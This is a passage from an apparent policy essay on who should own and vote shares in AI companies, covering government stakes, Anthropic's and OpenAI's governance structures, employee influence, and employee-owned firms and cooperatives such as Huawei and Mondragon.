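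Informal influence is harder to limit by contract. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Tan, Intel's chief executive, called Lutnick before announcing a sale of $15 billion in new stock. The government did not buy any of the new stock, but Lutnick approved of the plan. The government's stake may not fully explain the call, since Trump had demanded Tan's removal before the government owned any shares.

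The stake was worth about $36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of almost $27 billion (Bloomberg Government, *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion*, 2026). But an Intel shareholder has sued Tan and Lutnick over the deal, alleging that the company's leaders breached their duties (Bloomberg Government, *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*, 2026).

Intel also warned its investors that the department could change the agreement on its own to comply with future federal law, and that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain. A future Congress could therefore free the government to vote as it liked. Permanently non-voting shares would be a firmer guarantee, though Congress could override that guarantee too.

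### Why keep the votes out

Supporters of passive ownership fear that politicians would use votes for political ends. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traces this worry to the creation of Social Security in 1935. Congress expected the pension scheme to build up large reserves, and policymakers debated whether to invest them in private companies. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported Social Security, worried that this would give Washington too much power over business, as did many supporters of the New Deal. Congress restricted the reserves to special government bonds, and within four years it had largely abandoned building them up.

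The Hoover Institution thinks the problem would remain even if a fund were passive, because public shareholders must still vote on company matters and politicians would press them to pursue goals other than returns. This overstates the problem, since a fund can hold non-voting shares or commit its votes in advance. Hoover proposes a fund with independent managers, modeled on Canada's pension fund.

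Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) gives the most detailed design for a passive stake. Kalash, who works at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, thinks a stake of 1% to 5% could give citizens some of the gains and make the companies more acceptable to a public that distrusts them. He would have a separate public fund hold the shares, rather than any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial task.

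Kalash's main fear about votes is that a government might use them to decide what AI systems may say. A government that can replace a steel company's directors can affect jobs and prices, but if it could replace the directors of a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions about politics, it might also affect elections. Supporters of public voting shares need to answer this, because they may distrust the government that controls the votes.

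The second danger Kalash sees is that, even without votes, the government would be an AI company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, and might go easy on it. He would therefore rule out any exemption from competition law, product liability or safety rules, and any favouritism in government contracts. Nor should the government have to rescue a failing company. It put nearly $50 billion into General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis and lost about $10 billion, according to OPB.

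These rules would help, but the same President and Congress would still oversee both the fund and the regulators. Suspending the fund's votes protects the company from the government much more reliably than it protects the public from a government that wants its shares to rise.

### The case for owning nothing

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, who wrote a book with him on AI and democracy, think that second danger is reason enough to avoid shares. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they agree with the senator that AI is concentrating wealth and power in too few hands, and they do not oppose a public fund outright. But they expect a government that profits from AI companies to weaken regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, suppress competition and push AI into places where it does not belong.

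Their example is the chip maker Nvidia. If its value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's holding would double too, so the managers of a public fund would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They also argue that Norway's stakes in oil companies have made its government slower to act on climate change. They think AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because the billionaires expect government favours worth more than the shares. Investors told Axios something similar about OpenAI's 5% offer, which one called a "political move".

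But the government already profits from successful companies because it taxes them. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so a company with $100 million of taxable profit owes $21 million. A 5% stake would add a claim on 5% of the remaining $79 million, bringing the government's total interest to about $25 million. A 50% stake would bring it to $60.5 million. By this measure, a 5% stake would make the conflict of interest about a fifth larger, and the 50% stake in the Senate bill would nearly triple it.

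Ownership also creates a stronger incentive than tax does to protect established companies. A fund that owns OpenAI's shares loses money if a newcomer overtakes OpenAI, so its managers have a reason to want the newcomer kept out. The tax office loses little, because it collects from whichever company wins the market. A fund that held a stake in every AI company would have less of this incentive.

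#### Taxes and public models

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would separate the two aims of the Senate bill. They would share the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use, or a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. As with a shareholding, the government would earn more as the industry grew, but the taxes would also make each use of AI more expensive. Anthropic said such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

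To influence how AI develops, they propose an "AI Public Option", models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. Private companies could continue to operate, but they would have to match or beat the public model to win customers. Switzerland has built an early example, Apertus. Public servants and researchers at Swiss universities trained it on appropriately licensed data, using a public supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. Schneier and Nathan Sanders concede that it cannot seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but rate it far ahead on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law.

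A public model can put pressure on private ones only if customers would switch. A school or a tax office might choose a weaker model that it could inspect, but a software company probably would not. A public model like Apertus also would not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would keep direct regulation for that, and see public models as an addition to it.

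#### Lower investment

Other opponents of a public stake care more about growth. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalisation. The Hoover Institution points out that oil stays in the ground whoever owns it, whereas the value of AI companies depends on people continuing to invest and invent. If the government takes part of the gains, founders and investors may put in less or move abroad.

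The Senate bill could have this effect because a company must give the fund a matching share whenever it issues a new one. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors for a data centre that will add $15 billion to its value. The investors must receive shares worth $10 billion, and the fund receives the same number for free. The company is now worth $115 billion, and the old shares are worth $95 billion of that. The private owners' half of the old shares has fallen from $50 billion to $47.5 billion, although the data centre added $5 billion more than it cost. The private owners gain only if the data centre adds more than twice what it cost.

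Private owners could avoid this by borrowing or by spending past profits, but many AI companies have no profits to spend. Congress could also fix it by making the fund pay for its matching shares, or by letting the public's stake fall below half as a company raised money. Defenders of the bill can say the first transfer is a one-time tax on existing value, so it cannot discourage work already done. That reply is weaker for future companies, whose founders would know they would lose half their stock once their AI revenue passed $200 million a year.

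Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, in a strong market for chip makers, so a government stake evidently doesn't always scare investors away. But this doesn't settle the matter, because the government held about a tenth of Intel and paid the company for it.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, adds in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that government directors on the boards of rival AI companies would tend to manage the industry as a whole, so the rivals would compete less. For this reason, US law already bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. Businesses might also choose an AI supplier for its connections to the White House rather than the quality of its product. The Senate bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, which answers part of the objection. People who fear a race to build dangerous systems might see some coordination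 as a benefit.

#### Taking property

Opponents can also argue that the bill would take private property, for which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation. Defenders can reply that the bill imposes a tax, and that Congress does not have to compensate taxpayers. An opponent might answer that an ordinary tax does not give the government half of the votes in a company. If a court ruled that the bill imposes a "direct" tax, the Constitution would also require Congress to divide the tax among the states by population, which would be almost impossible here. The Hoover Institution calls the bill's legality uncertain, and that seems right.

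Sanders offers a moral reply, arguing that the public helped to create the companies' value by producing their training data. Kalash makes a similar claim about companies that rely on public computing power, research grants or defence contracts. Neither argument justifies a stake of 50% in particular. A voluntary contribution of shares, like the one OpenAI discussed, would avoid most of the legal difficulty, but the companies would decide how much to offer.

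### Public authority without public shares

Governments can decide what companies may do without owning them. Drug regulators, for instance, hold no shares in manufacturers, but they read trial results and refuse to approve unsafe medicines. In the summer of 2026, the US government was using a similar power over OpenAI, though it owned none of the company. Tom's Hardware notes that Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model only days before news of the 5% offer.

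Conversely, the government became one of Intel's largest shareholders but received no special right to information. Officials would learn more from a law requiring AI companies to report safety tests before a release than they do from those shares. This weakens the argument that the public needs directors on company boards to learn about dangerous models in time, although a director may hear of problems that no one thought to include in a reporting rule.

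A law also applies to every company at once. Anthropic makes this point about jobs in its 2026 framework. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage how fast firms replace workers. It would do so only if those measures covered the whole field, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. The same reasoning applies to safety testing.

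The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would extend public authority to the training of models. Some developers write a set of principles, often called a constitution, and train a model to follow it. Under Abiri's proposal, citizens would deliberate on those principles, and special courts would apply them to difficult cases. Developers could use the courts' decisions in training. The company would remain private, and it would keep much of the practical control because it would still train the models and decide how much to spend on safety.

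Altman has said that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", according to Axios. But companies also lobby those representatives. People often support voting shares because they doubt that Congress will pass strict rules. However, the same politicians would choose the commissioners.

### Where the positions disagree

The three positions largely agree on the problem, but they rest on different beliefs about how owners and governments behave. One disagreement is over whether the public would really hold the votes. Supporters of the Senate bill count votes cast by a commission as the public's own. Supporters of passive ownership think citizens lose little by giving up votes they would never have cast themselves.

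The people who hold the votes also might not use them. A citizen with $125 of OpenAI stock has almost no reason to study its safety policy. A fund with full-time staff would have the time, but its managers could still find it easier to side with the company's board, even without a contract like Intel's.

Roemer's argument implies that small owners will accept less profit in exchange for less harm. Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect a public owner to accept more harm in exchange for more profit. They disagree partly about whether a public owner would count the returns or the accidents prevented. Officials may pay more attention to the returns, because a fund's value appears in every annual report and nobody sees the accidents that its votes prevented.

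They also disagree about whether broad ownership would improve oversight of managers. Sanders thinks private owners oversee companies only for profit and power. The Hoover Institution expects political owners to make commercial decisions worse, unless independent managers stand between them and the company.

Finally, a dividend might change what voters want from their government. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a safety rule that cut the payment by a tenth would cost each of them $100, and voters would complain to politicians. If the dividend came only from the 5% of OpenAI, the same rule would cost each person about 60 cents. A stake that small would probably not change voters' opinions, but it would also do very little for a family that had lost its income to AI.

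## What shares in AI companies let their holders decide today

At several leading AI companies, the vote on an ordinary share decides very little, although the Senate bill and the passive schemes both treat it as a valuable right that the public should either have or give up. Anthropic is the easiest to examine because it filed detailed papers in October 2026 for a stock market listing and sold shares to the public in November at $83 each.

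### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a listing, describes the company's common stock. In the table, "general matters" are those that go to the stockholders as a whole, such as a merger.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share on general matters, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
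| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

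Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote a trustee out.

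The trust's power over Claude is indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives oversee the staff who build and release the models. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

Even the trust's majority on the board can lapse in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. Until the trust filled it, its three directors could not outvote the three it had not chosen, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

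The founders' share works differently, because its votes grow with the number of Class A shares. If Class A shares carry 1,000 votes, the founders' share carries 1,004. If Anthropic sells another 1,000 Class A shares, the founders' share carries 2,008. The company can therefore raise any amount of money from the public without weakening the founders' control.

The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do so, they will own about 2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote. The gap between their ownership and their voting power would be much wider than in the dual-class firms that Bebchuk and colleagues cited.

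The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their share, so four of them can control its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. On a yes-or-no question, seven founders can deadlock only if somebody abstains. If one founder left, the remaining six could split three to three.

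The founders' control of Anthropic ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust would continue to choose most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it serves good governance rather than AI safety. For now, he says, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

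### What remains for public shareholders

Anthropic's filing warned that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. They still have the cash-flow right, but Mowshowitz writes that "There Will Be No Dividends", so shareholders who want money would have to sell. That would be a problem for the fund in the Senate bill, which could not sell shares to pay citizens.

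Shareholders can discipline managers by selling their shares, but how well this works depends on how much the company needs investors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private stock sale. Trades between investors since then have not changed the amount it raised. A fall in the share price would still hurt employees with stock and founders whose holdings were worth about $20 billion each at the offer price. Anthropic will probably also need more money from investors, because it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

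Delaware law also generally requires Class A holders to approve, in a separate vote, any change to the company's charter that would make their shares worse. The founders' share would not help to pass it. A public fund with half of the Class A shares could block such a change, but it could not use this power to stop the release of a model.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets holders of 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, whichever is less, sue directors who fail to strike a balance. At $83 a share, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. Such suits are hard to win because a court will normally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did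 not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

Business partners may have more influence than public shareholders, even without votes. Google invested about $10 billion in Anthropic at the time of the listing and had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock while also supplying computing equipment and offering to finance Anthropic's payments for it. Such partners can negotiate over supply and credit, while a citizen with ten shares has no similar bargaining power.

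Defenders of this structure can say that shareholders who wanted quick profits would make Anthropic less careful, and that the founders and trustees can resist them. That is plausible, but Anthropic would face pressure from competitors whoever held the votes. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic says that it will not slow the development of its most advanced models alone, and that its business will lose to rivals unless AI takes over the improvement of AI.

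### Would half of the shares be enough?

Anthropic's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders hold the other 50.1%. A public fund that bought half of the Class A shares would have 24.95% of the vote, and would lose to the founders even if every other Class A holder sided with it. The fund could not elect any director whom the founders and the trust opposed.

The Senate bill is meant to avoid this by giving the fund a matching number of every class. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share, but two shares cannot each carry 50.1% of the vote. If they split that percentage equally, the fund would have exactly 50% of the vote, with 25.05% from its Class F share and 24.95% from its Class A shares. The founders' company would have 25.05%, and the other Class A holders 24.95%.

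The fund could then block any general resolution, but it would need a few votes from private shareholders to pass one. It would still not control the board, because with a second Class T share the fund and the trust would have one vote each. Directors of a Delaware company normally stay in office until their successors are elected, so in a deadlock the directors the trust had already chosen would normally remain.

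If the founders' share expired and the fund held only half of the Class A shares, the fund would have half of the general vote. On a board of seven, it might fill three seats, but the trust would fill the other four. A public stake would therefore have to include a say over the Class T share to control the board. A law could instead change the trust without transferring any stock, for example by letting citizens or Congress choose some of the trustees.

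Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund resembles the passive schemes. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose income to AI.

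The fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, or a little over $200 for each US resident. The shares carry no votes. Anthropic wholly owns the company that holds them, so the public has no control over the gifts either. Even the passive proposals would give the public more, since an outside public fund would own its shares.

### OpenAI

OpenAI also has Class N stock, but it works in the opposite way, giving the OpenAI Foundation the power to pick the board. The foundation does not need a large financial stake to use that power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the equity, and employees and other investors received 47%. Microsoft received about 27%, but had much less power over the company than the foundation did.

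If OpenAI issued enough ordinary shares to give a public fund half of the company, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%, but the foundation would still choose the board. A gift of 5% in ordinary shares, the size OpenAI discussed with the Trump administration, would give the public even less influence. A stock market listing would let ordinary investors buy OpenAI shares but would not necessarily change who appoints the directors.

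The public's interest in the foundation depends on its charitable purpose and on the officials who enforce that purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before the restructuring, including protections for the foundation's authority over safety, which gave elected officials some influence without any shares. But when the new structure began, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was overseeing decisions that most of its own directors had helped make.

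### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders of older technology companies mostly keep control through shares with ten votes each. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B stock and a little over half of all votes. Meta also has one-vote and ten-vote shares, and Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of its votes with less than 15% of its stock.

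A fund that owned half of the one-vote shares would have about 20% of the votes at Alphabet and about 19% at Meta. In 2025 Alphabet had about 5.8 billion one-vote shares and roughly 850 million ten-vote shares, which makes 14.3 billion votes in total, and the fund would hold 2.9 billion of them. The Meta figure comes from the same calculation.

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, adopted shares with extra votes for Musk before it went public in June. Its public shareholders bought into a combined rocket company and AI developer in which Musk is the dominant voter.

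Investors have not punished companies for such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap in returns may partly exist because founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms. Returns to shareholders also don't measure harm to anyone else.

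#### A vote on AI at Meta

In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital filed a shareholder proposal asking Meta to report on the risks of false information that generative AI produces or spreads through its platforms. The proposal won about 17% of the votes, but that total includes the extra votes that some shares carry, which can hide how much support a proposal has among other shareholders.

Zuckerberg's shares would have made up roughly two-thirds of the votes cast at a normal turnout. If he voted against the proposal, about half of the other votes were in favour. He could have defeated it even if every other shareholder had supported it.

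Equal votes would not have guaranteed a different result. Apple gives each share one vote, and a proposal there in February 2024 for a report on its use of AI won only 37.5% of the vote, with Norway's public fund among its supporters. In the US, such proposals are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one that passes. They mainly show managers how many owners are unhappy, and at Meta the headline figure made that number look small.

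### Staff as owners

Where AI companies already have broad ownership, the owners are mostly employees. They are better placed than citizens to oversee AI, because they see unreleased models and know who is cutting corners. But their shares often carry no votes, as with the Alphabet Class C stock that Google grants its staff.

OpenAI's employees could not vote on its board in November 2023. They held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of the profits of a company that a nonprofit controlled. On November 17, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

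Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was back by November 22 with a mostly new board.

#### Why they signed

Money is the obvious explanation. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. Units that would sell for $2 million in that deal were worth about $670,000 at the earlier price, and might have been worth nothing if the company collapsed. The sale went ahead in early 2024.

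But more than nine in ten employees signed, including recent recruits who presumably had fewer units to sell. Microsoft had also promised to match their pay, although that may not have covered the gains they expected from the sale. Many employees admired Altman and had joined because of him, so loyalty probably explains some of the signatures.

Distrust of the board is at least as plausible an explanation for the staff's support for Altman. The directors gave staff no detailed reason for dismissing him, and in their letter staff accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the end of the company, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him.

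Everyone signed the same public letter, so it can't be used to tell these motives apart. The employees had no votes. Their power came from their ability to leave, since OpenAI could not operate without them and a rich competitor was ready to hire them. Their financial stake may have given them a reason to use that power.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review therefore doesn't support describing the episode as owners defeating a board that wanted more safety. Still, the nonprofit board was supposed to be able to overrule people with a financial interest in the company, and it could not do so when nearly all of the staff had one.

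#### Shares that bought silence

OpenAI's equity could also discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing units they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. OpenAI could bar former employees from future sales of units, which mattered because a private company's units are otherwise hard to sell.

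Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He estimated that the profit participation units he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much to be free to describe their former employer's safety practices.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that let the company cancel units. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. It dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

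One employee's refusal and a journalist's reporting brought about the change, without a vote. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. A public fund would not face this threat, because a company could not easily cancel a government's shares. Employees would be safer with listed stock they already owned, but the company could still decide how much new stock to give them.

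#### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Staff have since campaigned mainly over military work, with mixed results. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. About 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff then tried to join the Communication Workers Union, but Google did not restore the promise. In 2018, however, it had let a contract to analyse drone footage expire after about 4,000 employees signed a petition.

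Microsoft employees protested through 2025 against the company's sales of cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military, and the company dismissed several of them. In August, the Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft partly met the protesters' demands by cutting off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's president thanked the newspaper for its reporting, so the press probably mattered at least as much as the protests.

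The largest dispute of 2026 began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI, who stood to gain if a competitor lost business, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The letter had no formal power over any of the companies. OpenAI made its own agreement with the military anyway, then added wording against domestic surveillance after critics objected. Anthropic sued, and the investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that the government's label was unlawful retaliation.

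Former staff had more success on a question of ownership. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court for permission to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's plan to free itself from its nonprofit's control. In May, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees' influence on that decision is hard to judge, because only the attorneys general had the legal power to object.

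These campaigns relied on petitions, protests, a union drive and the courts. None depended on a shareholder vote, though many of the people involved owned stock. A petition is easier to organise than a vote because organisers don't have to wait for an annual meeting or consider how many shares each signatory holds.

Anthropic has now given its staff a formal vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), an early report, described special employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues. Because those shares have no financial value, an employee's vote does not depend on how much stock they own, and employees who lose money from a safety measure can still vote for it. But employees usually own ordinary stock or hope to receive some, so their votes are only partly separate from their financial interests. These Class E shares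 also cover only a few matters, and the staff would need the founders' support to overrule the trust.

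## Which decisions reach the owners of employee-owned firms and cooperatives

Staff at AI companies have mostly had to argue for changes without a vote. Workers who own their whole firm, and customers who own their shop or bank, usually have votes, but rarely on what the firm makes or how carefully it works. Most elect a board that hires the managers, while some vote only when someone wants to sell the business.

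### What an ESOP's members vote on

The US Internal Revenue Code's *Qualifications for tax credit employee stock ownership plans* sets the minimum for pass-through voting. In listed companies and others with registered shares, workers also vote on the election of directors.

In private companies, members of an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) have a legal right to vote on a merger or consolidation, a liquidation or dissolution, the sale of substantially all of a business's assets, a restructuring of the company's capital or share classes, and any similar transaction that the Treasury adds. This right does not cover directors, pay, products or safety. Most ESOPs are in private companies, so in most plans the members have no legal right to elect the board, though a company can choose to grant them one and some do.

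Workers may not decide the result even of a merger vote, because their voting right covers only the shares already in their accounts. Many plans borrow money to buy the employer's stock and move it into workers' accounts gradually, as the company repays the loan. The trustee normally votes the shares that have not yet been moved.

Suppose an ESOP owns all 1,000 shares of a private firm with 100 workers, and 400 of the shares are in workers' accounts. Accounts usually grow with pay and length of service, so the 30 most senior workers might hold 240 of the 400 and the other 70 workers 160. If the senior workers favour a merger and the others oppose it, the trustee casts 240 votes for the merger and 160 against, as the workers instruct. The trustee chooses how to vote the remaining 600 shares, and so decides the outcome.

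The law lets a private firm's plan instead give each participant one vote, with the trustee voting the plan's shares in the same proportions. Under that rule, 700 of the 1,000 votes would go against the merger. The choice of voting rule can therefore reverse the outcome, and the company makes that choice when it writes the plan.

A buyer can also avoid the workers' vote in a private firm by purchasing the plan's shares instead of merging with the company. The trustee decides whether to sell and does not legally have to ask the workers first.

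### Who chooses the trustee

The board picks the trustee and can usually replace it. In a private firm, the trustee votes the plan's shares in the election of directors, so where the ESOP owns the whole company, the directors choose who decides whether they keep their seats. The trustee may be a bank, a specialist trust company or one of the firm's own managers. Some trustees only carry out the instructions of a committee, which the board may also appoint.

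The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires trustees to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, even when the board wants something else. Members and the Department of Labor can sue a trustee who does not. But in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court interpreted that interest as financial, such as retirement income. This excludes members' interest in keeping their jobs or living near a safer factory.

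If employees owned an AI company through a trust, a trustee who wanted to elect directors willing to delay a profitable model would have to defend the choice as good for the value of the shares. That might be possible, since a serious accident could ruin the company, but it would be much harder if most of the harm fell on outsiders who were unlikely to win damages. If the company was private, its staff would vote on a merger with a rival but would have no legal right to choose the directors or to decide when a model was ready.

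### Huawei's virtual shares

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips, is the most prominent technology company that describes itself as employee-owned. According to its *Corporate Fact Sheet*, 169,054 current and retired employees own the whole company. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, held about 0.59% at the end of 2025.

Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, used company databases, court cases and Chinese press reports to investigate what the employees owned. At the time, Ren owned about 1% of the holding company that owns Huawei's operating company, and a "trade union committee" owned the other 99%. Employees had given up their real shares in 2001 in exchange for virtual ones, which entitled them by contract to part of the profits. Virtual shares carried no vote in either company and could not be transferred, and the committee bought them back at a low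 fixed price when an employee left.

Balding and Clarke also noted that under Chinese rules, the assets of a dissolved union pass to the union body above it, and that the Communist Party controls the federation at the top. They concluded that the employees did not own Huawei, and that Huawei could be considered state-owned if the committee worked as Chinese unions generally do. They made the second conclusion conditional because nobody outside the company knew the committee's internal rules.

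Ten days later, Huawei invited foreign journalists to question Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of its board. In the transcript from Huawei (2019), Jiang said the union has two separate functions. It does ordinary union work, such as running basketball and photography clubs. It also holds the employees' shares, because Chinese law limits a company of Huawei's type to 50 registered shareholders. If the union closed, Jiang said, the value of the shares would go to the employees who held them.

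Jiang's best argument was that employees risk their own money. They buy their shares at a price based on the company's net assets and lose money if that value falls, which cannot happen under a simple profit-sharing scheme. This makes the virtual shares look more like an investment than Balding and Clarke allowed, though it does not give employees control. The National Center for Employee Ownership, a US research group, took a position between the two. Its *Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019) summarised the professors' finding as saying that the staff own 99% of the equity's value but have no control rights.

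Huawei says its employees elect 115 representatives, with one vote per share, so senior staff with large holdings have more votes. The representatives serve five-year terms, according to Balding and Clarke. They elect the 17 directors, whom the shareholders' meeting then formally votes in. According to Huawei's *Corporate Governance*, the shareholders' meeting also decides on capital increases and how profits are distributed. The board approves the company's strategy, its budget, its senior managers and its entry into new industries.

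Ren can veto candidates for the board, changes to the company's capital and amendments to its governing rules. Jiang stressed that Ren can only block such decisions, not make them. Still, with 0.59% of the shares, he can stop the owners of the rest from electing a director he opposes. Balding and Clarke add that a contract is easier to break than a property right, because a company that breaks a contract owes damages at most.

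### One member, one vote

Cooperatives avoid some of these problems because their members are legally the owners and normally have one vote each. Members elect a board, usually at an annual meeting, and the board appoints the chief executive. In most cooperatives, members also vote directly on changes to the bylaws, on mergers and on closing the business. Worker cooperatives tend to let their members vote on more, such as the annual accounts, the division of the surplus and the admission of new members. In a small one, such as a bakery with a dozen worker-owners, members can also decide the opening hours at the same meeting.

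That becomes impossible with thousands of members, so larger cooperatives rely on representatives. Mondragon, in Spain's Basque Country, has done this for longer and on a larger scale than almost any other group of worker cooperatives. It began in 1956 with a small factory and now has around 80 cooperatives and 70,000 workers, in businesses including machine tools, car parts and supermarkets.

#### Mondragon's councils

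Each Mondragon cooperative is a separate company with its own general assembly. Every member has one vote in it, including the chief executive, who may earn about six times as much as the lowest-paid member. New members pay in a capital stake of around €15,000, often in instalments from their wages.

The assembly meets at least once a year. It approves the accounts and the main business plan, votes on the pay scale and decides how to use the surplus. Part of the surplus must go into the cooperative's reserves and into education and community projects. The members' part goes into their individual accounts. These accounts pay interest, but members can generally withdraw the full balance only when they leave or retire.

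The assembly also elects a governing council from among the members, usually for four-year terms, with half of the seats up for election every two years. Council members keep their ordinary jobs. The governing council appoints the chief executive, who runs the business with a team of senior managers. Shop-floor workers and office staff elect a separate social council, department by department. It advises on pay, safety and working conditions, and passes complaints and news between workers and managers, but it cannot overrule the managers.

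A congress of about 650 delegates sets rules for the whole group on matters such as pay and how the cooperatives support each other. Each cooperative accepts these rules voluntarily and can leave the group. In December 2022 the members of two of the largest, the lift maker Orona and the industrial group Ulma, voted to leave, by about 70% and 80%. Together the two employed more than 10,000 people, and few shareholders of ordinary companies ever make a decision of that size themselves.

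The general assembly does not always side with workers who object to management. *Making Mondragon* (1988), by William Foote Whyte and Kathleen King Whyte, describes a 1974 strike by about 400 workers at Ulgor, the original Mondragon cooperative, over a new system for grading jobs. The governing council expelled 17 of the leaders, and the general assembly upheld the expulsions. A later assembly let them return. The members made the final decision both times, but only after the managers and the council had designed the grading system and punished its opponents.

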